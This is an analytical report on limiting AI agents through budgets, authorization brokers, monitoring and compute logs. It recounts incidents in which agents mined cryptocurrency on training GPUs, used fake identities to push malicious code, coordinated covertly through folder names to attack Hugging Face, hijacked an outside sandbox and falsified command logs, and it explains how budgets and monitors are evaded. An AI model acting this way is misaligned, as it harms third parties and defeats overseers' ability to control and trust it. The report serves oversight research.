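When an agent has a $50 budget, outside resources worth $100 cut the company's leverage from 50 points to 8 and raise the agent's chance of success by 25 points. If the agent already has $450, the same resources raise its chance of success by less than 2 points. The tighter budget therefore makes them 15 times as valuable to the agent. A company that cuts a budget to gain more control may give its agent a stronger reason to seek resources elsewhere.

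The size of this effect depends on the formula, which is only an illustration, but the effect appears whenever each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Real agents may respond to incentives less predictably, although the older models in PropensityBench used forbidden tools more often under various kinds of pressure.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect their scheme to work if it is voluntary, because an agent could present false credentials and some sellers would prefer not to check. They would eventually require agents to identify themselves in transactions and businesses to verify those identities. They also concede that, without A-corps, sophisticated agents with harmful goals would look for resources in less visible ways.

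Even a legal duty for sellers to verify buyers would not stop an agent from misusing a computer it can already reach, because that requires no purchase.

### GPUs diverted to mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an agent that appears to have obtained resources elsewhere. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an open-source model for coding and other multi-step tasks. ROME attempted tasks in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and received rewards when it succeeded.

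Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the company's internal network, while others looked like traffic from cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrongly configured server or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

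The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the traffic. The agent had diverted some of the GPUs, the chips used for training, to mining. In another instance, it opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote access to a company machine.

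The task instructions did not include any of this, and the agent did not need to do it to complete the tasks. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning.

That explanation is incomplete. Mined coins would help an agent pass a coding test only if it could spend them on something useful, and the paper does not report that the agent tried to do so. It also does not identify the wallet that would have received the coins. The case is good evidence that an agent can use computing power without permission, but weaker evidence that this agent did so to gain resources for its goal.

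The idea of mining may also have come from outside. The matching records make an unrelated break-in unlikely, but the agent could have run malicious code in its working files or followed instructions hidden there. The team drew material for its training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and its later safety tests deliberately include malicious files and hidden instructions. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these explanations because the account of the incident contains no log extracts and omits the number of GPUs involved and how long they were mining.

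A token budget would probably not have stopped the mining, since a program that is already running uses no tokens. The cost would also have been hard to spot, because the team had already set aside the GPUs for training, and a GPU hour costs the same whether it is used for training or mining. Mining would slow the training, but the paper explains that GPUs in this kind of training are often partly idle anyway while a few slow attempts finish. A laboratory's compute records would help only if they showed what each chip was doing.

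The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden hazards. In some, a routine editing job nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. The team then trained the model on examples of safe behaviour in such tasks. This training tries to counteract the tendency itself, which a budget does not do.

### Accounts that cost nothing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a better-documented incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts in total at a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

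On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unauthorised behaviour had started on 25 July, so some of it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

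AISI found 19 actions that went outside the limits of the test and were directed at real people and organisations. They occurred in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not nine independent failures.

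That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The resources in this case were accounts, and setting them up required no spending that a budget would have recorded. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. A spending cap on each run could not have prevented this, because it would not have covered accounts left by earlier agents.

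This incident fits Bostrom's argument better than ROME's mining does. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the challenge, and the fake identities served that purpose. The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI's instructions accidentally suggested that no permitted solution existed. An agent gains the most from finding other resources when it cannot succeed with what it has. But this does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

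AISI warns against generalising from a few events that occurred under unusually permissive conditions. It also does not know when the agents recognised that they were acting in the real world, or how far they treated the challenge as fictional.

AISI's monitoring raised the alarm, although AISI had not designed it to watch agents. AISI is now adding monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside the evaluation's scope. It is also restricting internet access more precisely in this kind of test. Both measures raise c in the inequality above.

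### A purchase within budget that gives an agent new powers

Agents can also obtain too much through an approved purchase. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that payment checks and budgets apply to the transaction, while the danger may lie in what the agent receives. They give three examples:

| Purchase | What the payment record contains | What the agent receives |
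|---|---|---|
| One isolated, read-only server for up to $20 | The right price, seller and delivery | A server with an administrator's access and a connection to outside networks |
| Free workers, under four different names | No spending | Four workers, although the task allows only one |
| A service that the agent returns for a refund | The money back in the budget | An access key that still works |

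A spending rule that uses only payment records can't distinguish between two purchases with identical records, even if one delivers a safe server and the other a dangerous one. The rule must either allow both purchases or refuse both, so it can't block the dangerous server without also blocking the safe one.

Cloud companies already offer partial remedies. Amazon separates permission to launch a server from permission to give that server a particular identity, and the identity determines what the server may do. Google has a similar requirement. Zhu and Wang want one system that works across different providers and also covers accounts, access keys and new agents. Its main idea is to hold whatever the agent has obtained, inspect it, and only then activate it. For the $20 server, the process would go like this:

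1. The agent proposes the purchase. The software checks that the task allows it and reserves the money.
2. The provider creates the server. The access key goes to a broker, a separate program that keeps it in a vault the agent cannot open.
3. The software asks the provider what the server can actually do, including which data and networks it can reach and whether it can create further agents. If a detail is missing, the software must assume a safe upper limit or keep the server on hold.
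4. The software compares those powers with what the task permits, taking into account everything the agent already holds. Here it finds the administrator's access and refuses to activate the server, even though the company has paid for it.
5. If the server had passed, the agent would have received a reference to it instead of the key. The broker would check each protected use of the server again, in case the rules or the server had changed.

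The software should check everything the agent holds, because two resources that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. A company might let an agent read confidential files or publish on the internet, but not both. If the software checked each permission separately, it would approve both.

The same approach closes the loophole of the four free workers. The software links the different names to whoever controls them, so the second worker already exceeds the limit. Splitting a purchase into several orders, or getting a new approval under the same policy, does not reset the count. This is stricter than a session budget, which resets every session.

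The software also records payment, delivery and permission separately, because a server can be paid for and delivered but not activated, and a refunded service can still be active. A refund does not make room for a replacement until the provider confirms that the old access has ended or the company has permanently blocked it.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 scripted sequences of events, covering five kinds of resource. It accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separate checking program reached the same decisions and also rejected all 89 records the researchers had tampered with.

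They also ran 18 cases with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container.

These results show that the design handles the cases it was written for, but not how often it would catch a real agent. Even if the 40 unsafe sequences had been a random sample of unsafe purchases, a perfect score would still be consistent with the design missing about 7 per cent of such purchases. The sequences were not a random sample, and a real agent might try something the researchers did not think of.

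The proofs also assume that every purchase, delivery and protected use goes through the broker, and that the provider accurately reports what a resource can do. AISI's agents had open internet access and could create accounts without a broker. ROME's GPUs were already part of the training system, so a broker would have had no delivery to inspect. The design would have suited DN42's agent better, because that agent used its operator's key to get oversized servers from a cloud provider. A company would have to block other routes to the internet before it could rely on a broker.

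The information needed to decide whether to activate a resource may also be missing. Zhu and Wang examined 32 sets of data fields from five existing sources, and none contained all of it. A company could supply the missing details from its own records or ask the provider. If it cannot get them, the system will keep harmless resources on hold too, and employees may look for a way around it.

### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

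When an agent pays with a company card, the bank can decline the payment, and the company can set a limit or cancel the card. But with cryptocurrency, anyone who has a wallet's private key, a secret number, can authorise a transfer from it, and usually nobody can decline or reverse the transfer. An agent with the key therefore controls the money directly, and a cap at the company's gateway or model provider does not apply.

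A company can keep some control over an agent's cryptocurrency wallet by withholding the private key from the agent. A separate program could hold the key and sign only transfers below a set amount to approved recipients, or the company could require a person to co-sign large payments. Many cryptocurrencies also record every transfer publicly, so a company that knows the wallet's address can see each payment as it happens. The record shows the amount and the receiving address, but not what the agent bought or can do with it.

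These controls cover only the wallets that the company knows about. An agent that can run code can create a new wallet in seconds, for free and without proving anyone's identity. Arbel and colleagues reject blockchains, the shared ledgers behind most cryptocurrencies, as a basis for A-corps because blockchains were designed to work anonymously and without government involvement, while an A-corp is supposed to connect each agent's actions to a known person. Many exchanges must identify their customers, and some issuers can freeze their coins, but an agent could avoid exchanges by dealing directly with sellers that accept cryptocurrency.

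An agent's wallet can also receive money from outside the company. If the wallet starts with W dollars and the agent spends s dollars an hour and earns r dollars an hour, the money lasts W/(s − r) hours when s is greater than r, and never runs out otherwise. For example, an agent that spends $20 an hour empties a $100 wallet in five hours if it earns nothing, but in 20 hours if it earns $15 an hour.

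Refusing to top up the wallet would then have no effect, so the company would have to cut off the agent's access to the model or shut down the servers it runs on. Even that would fail if the agent had moved to servers it paid for itself and was running a model that anyone can download.

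## Do AI laboratories ration computing power among their own agents?

OpenAI gave its agents individual budgets in at least one large set of tests, but the budgets did not stop hundreds of those agents from attacking another company in July 2026. OpenAI has kept the size of the budgets confidential. The controls it has described since then are mainly ways to contain, monitor and stop agents.

### Computing power without an invoice

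A company that buys tokens gets a bill for them, but a laboratory runs its models on chips that it owns or rents, so its own agents' work may never appear on an invoice. The cost of that work depends on what else the chips could have done. Suppose a million tokens cost the laboratory $1 to produce and sell for $10. An agent that uses a million tokens costs the laboratory $1 if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but $10 in lost sales if customers are waiting for them.

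A dollar cap works only if the laboratory sets an internal price for computing power, which should rise when chips are scarce. The laboratory could also ration GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) or run queued jobs in order of importance.

Some employees use very large numbers of tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company's top user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Six years earlier, the top user's total was about 100,000. But Fortune (2026) had already reported that OpenAI's top user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March, more than twice Altman's monthly figure. Altman may have been describing a typical month, or usage may have fallen since March.

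The American Bazaar reports that Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, once used 603 billion tokens worth $1.3 million in 30 days, or about $2.16 per million tokens. At that price, 100 billion tokens would be worth about $216,000, or 144 times Uber's monthly cap for one coding tool. OpenAI's own cost was probably lower, since it sells the tokens its staff use.

When one person's normal usage is this high, a runaway agent would barely change the total. This is partly why METR's stolen key went unnoticed for three weeks.

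Laboratories also run models that nobody else has. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

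A rogue deployment needs chips, so it would be harder to hide in a laboratory that tracked what every chip was running. But a laboratory is its own provider, so it cannot rely on an outside provider's cap as its customers can. Its agents may also be working on the infrastructure that would have to enforce their limits.

### Approvals that ask about risk

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

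These reviews resemble budget approvals, since work can't continue until somebody agrees. But the reviewer judges how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work, not what the experiment costs, so even a cheap experiment could fail if the model is dangerous.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that laboratories should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI. Even an imperfect safety case would give a reviewer a chance to ask how many agents will run at once, for how long, and which systems they will share.

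OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as generating the model output it checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring covers all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, and all use of the more recent Astra model. OpenAI treats this as an internal research cost and doesn't pass it on to customers.

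When the number of chips is fixed, reserving computing power for monitoring also limits the agents. A team with 120 GPU-hours that must keep 20 for monitoring can spend only 100 on its agents, so they do about 17 per cent less work than they could with all 120. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models' work across the company's research infrastructure and can stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

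1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

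The whole process takes up to 35 seconds because the permission check relies on stored information that may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the process immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it governs until the service works again.

OpenAI says the system connects every research job that uses a model. ifeng (凤凰网) reports that it already covers all frontier research and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. The account describes alerts, pauses and stops but does not mention any allowance of tokens or GPU-hours.

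Like a hard cap, a halt order blocks an agent's next request. But, like the stop button in Article 14, it is used after a decision that something is wrong, regardless of how much of its budget the agent has used.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to act. At the UK's AI Security Institute, some unauthorised behaviour went unnoticed for up to three days, and a faster stop command would not have shortened that delay. Laboratories therefore have good reason to keep budgets as a backup.

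A halt order also gives an agent much less chance to save its work or pass it to another agent than a visible budget does. That helps if the agent is misbehaving, but it can leave a legitimate change half finished. Thirty-five seconds is also almost four times as long as the PocketOS agent took to delete a database.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face had budgets

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July, and gave them "varying budgets". Many ran for several days. OpenAI redacted the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the budgets were or whether they were set in tokens, time or something else.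 METR's account of the launch doesn't mention a limit for the whole group.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they shared a store of software packages. Some found that they could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, so agents with those tasks had nothing to gain from further honest attempts.

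The agents' individual budgets did not limit what they could do together. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as a "better-resourced successor", then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

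Small budgets also made some agents more willing to take risks. The coordinating agent told others that, for experiments that might crash an agent's run, they should recruit agents with little budget left. If an agent has a probability q of completing a task worth V, it loses an expected value of q·V when an experiment ends its run. As its budget runs out, q approaches zero, and so does this loss. In one case, an agent was urged to try something that could crash its system permanently, and its record stops soon afterwards.

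Agents also agreed to such experiments for reasons other than a low budget. Many wrote that they wanted to help the other agents. One with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early because it believed it had already lost its chance of a good score.

### Would a tighter limit have prevented the attack?

METR's reconstruction shows how long each stage took:

| Time since the first message on the main board | Event |
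|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 10 hours | The successor with a larger budget arrives |
| 35 hours | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 54 hours | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 65 hours | Another agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 74 hours | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators |

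A 24-hour limit for each agent might have slowed the attack but would not have ended the collaboration, because the messages stayed on the board after an agent stopped, and OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

A two-day limit on the whole experiment looks better in hindsight. The first of these agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the experiment would have ended about 12 hours before any agent found the credentials. But the board would have remained unless OpenAI had also deleted it, and a later group of agents did rediscover it after 13 July.

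Running fewer agents would have helped less than it might seem. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent joined the board. At that rate, up to 60 out of 1,000 agents would have joined, about as many as had posted in the first three hours, and those early members had already worked out how to calculate the flags. A group of 60 would probably have made less progress at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents worked in parallel, although individual agents made the main breakthroughs.

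Running out of budget probably did not end the attack either. Some agents stopped together on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process killed them, because it found no sign that they expected their budgets to run out then. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Heavy use of the package store had given OpenAI an earlier warning. On 4 July, agents used the store so much that it failed, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and moved to a clean copy of the store, which erased the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

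A limit on new entries in that store might have mattered more than a token budget. Between 7 and 13 July, agents created about 1.1 million entries on the main board, or more than 900 per participating agent. Most were fragments of files, and the average file took almost 190 entries. A low limit would have made files very hard to share and could have alerted staff within hours. Giving each agent a separate store would have been even safer.

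Investigating the agents' actions afterwards also took a lot of computing power. METR's team of three used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the board and about 1,300 agent records, or roughly $300 per record. Many records were millions of tokens long, so the team relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during the investigation, which the original limit would have slowed.

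### Could workload records reveal unexplained activity?

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose detailed records of how AI companies use their chips. The purpose is to verify that a company has slowed its development of more capable AI, by shifting computing power from research to serving customers, for example. Each company would log all its GPU-hours, with further details that depend on the kind of work:

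| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Main details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and data, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Internal use of a model | The access key | Model, tokens, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Serving customers | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens, and whether the data feeds into training |
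| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, and the jobs it monitors |

Records of model use would also include a transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep the data. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, separate work that makes AI more capable from other work, and estimate how many chips were idle. It might publish the shares every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

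The most useful details for overseeing agents are the links between jobs. Software could use them to trace each job back to the agent that started it, and from there to a person. Staff could then investigate any job that could not be traced to a person, or whose owner did not recognise it. This could expose a simple rogue deployment even if it used very few chips.

The published totals would be much too coarse for this. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6 per cent of two weeks' computing is about 2 million GPU-hours, enough to run 6,000 chips continuously for the same two weeks.

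They also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. A hidden project with 0.1 per cent of that computing power would have a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any one report and a 54 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a year. To detect it, a reader would still have to realise that its description was false.

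Even the detailed log would not show that an agent had misused an approved job. The ExploitGym runs were approved evaluations, so their owner, model and GPU-hours could all have looked normal. ROME's mining could also have looked normal, because it used chips already assigned to training. In the ExploitGym case, the transcripts would contain better evidence, but somebody would have to read them.

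Agents can also use computers that are not in the log. Before attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a sandbox that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal and ran code there. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside computing power among the main ways to defeat their scheme.

An agent that uses its owner's account is even harder to tell apart from the owner. OpenAI describes an internal model that used its owner's account to explore other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter colleagues' machines. OpenAI's new monitoring did not detect this behaviour, which the company judged to be of low severity. A log that recorded only the owner's name would not have revealed it either; the log would need to record which agent opened each connection.

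The agents must also be unable to tamper with the log. In about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small tests of this technique, but it could not rule out subtler changes. A laboratory could compare the log with measurements taken directly from the chips, which an agent would find harder to falsify.

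### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

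OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both this law and the EU's AI Act. Its risk assessments cover models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. For internal models, the concern is that they could get around oversight. That might include an agent that secretly started copies of itself, but it would not include one that wasted a million GPU-hours on a failed test.

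In its separate Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches the most dangerous level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, but that the EU's AI Act requires frontier laboratories to adopt such a policy.

Neither law limits how much computing power a laboratory's agents may use. Under both laws, whether a model is covered depends partly on how much computing power was used to train it, but not on how much its agents use afterwards.

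Dean and Larsen would first put their disclosures in the framework that SB 53 requires, because a company can face penalties for misreporting there. They would later move them to documents that carry greater liability, such as financial disclosures. Executives legally responsible for the totals would have a strong reason to find out how their companies' chips were being used, including by agents.
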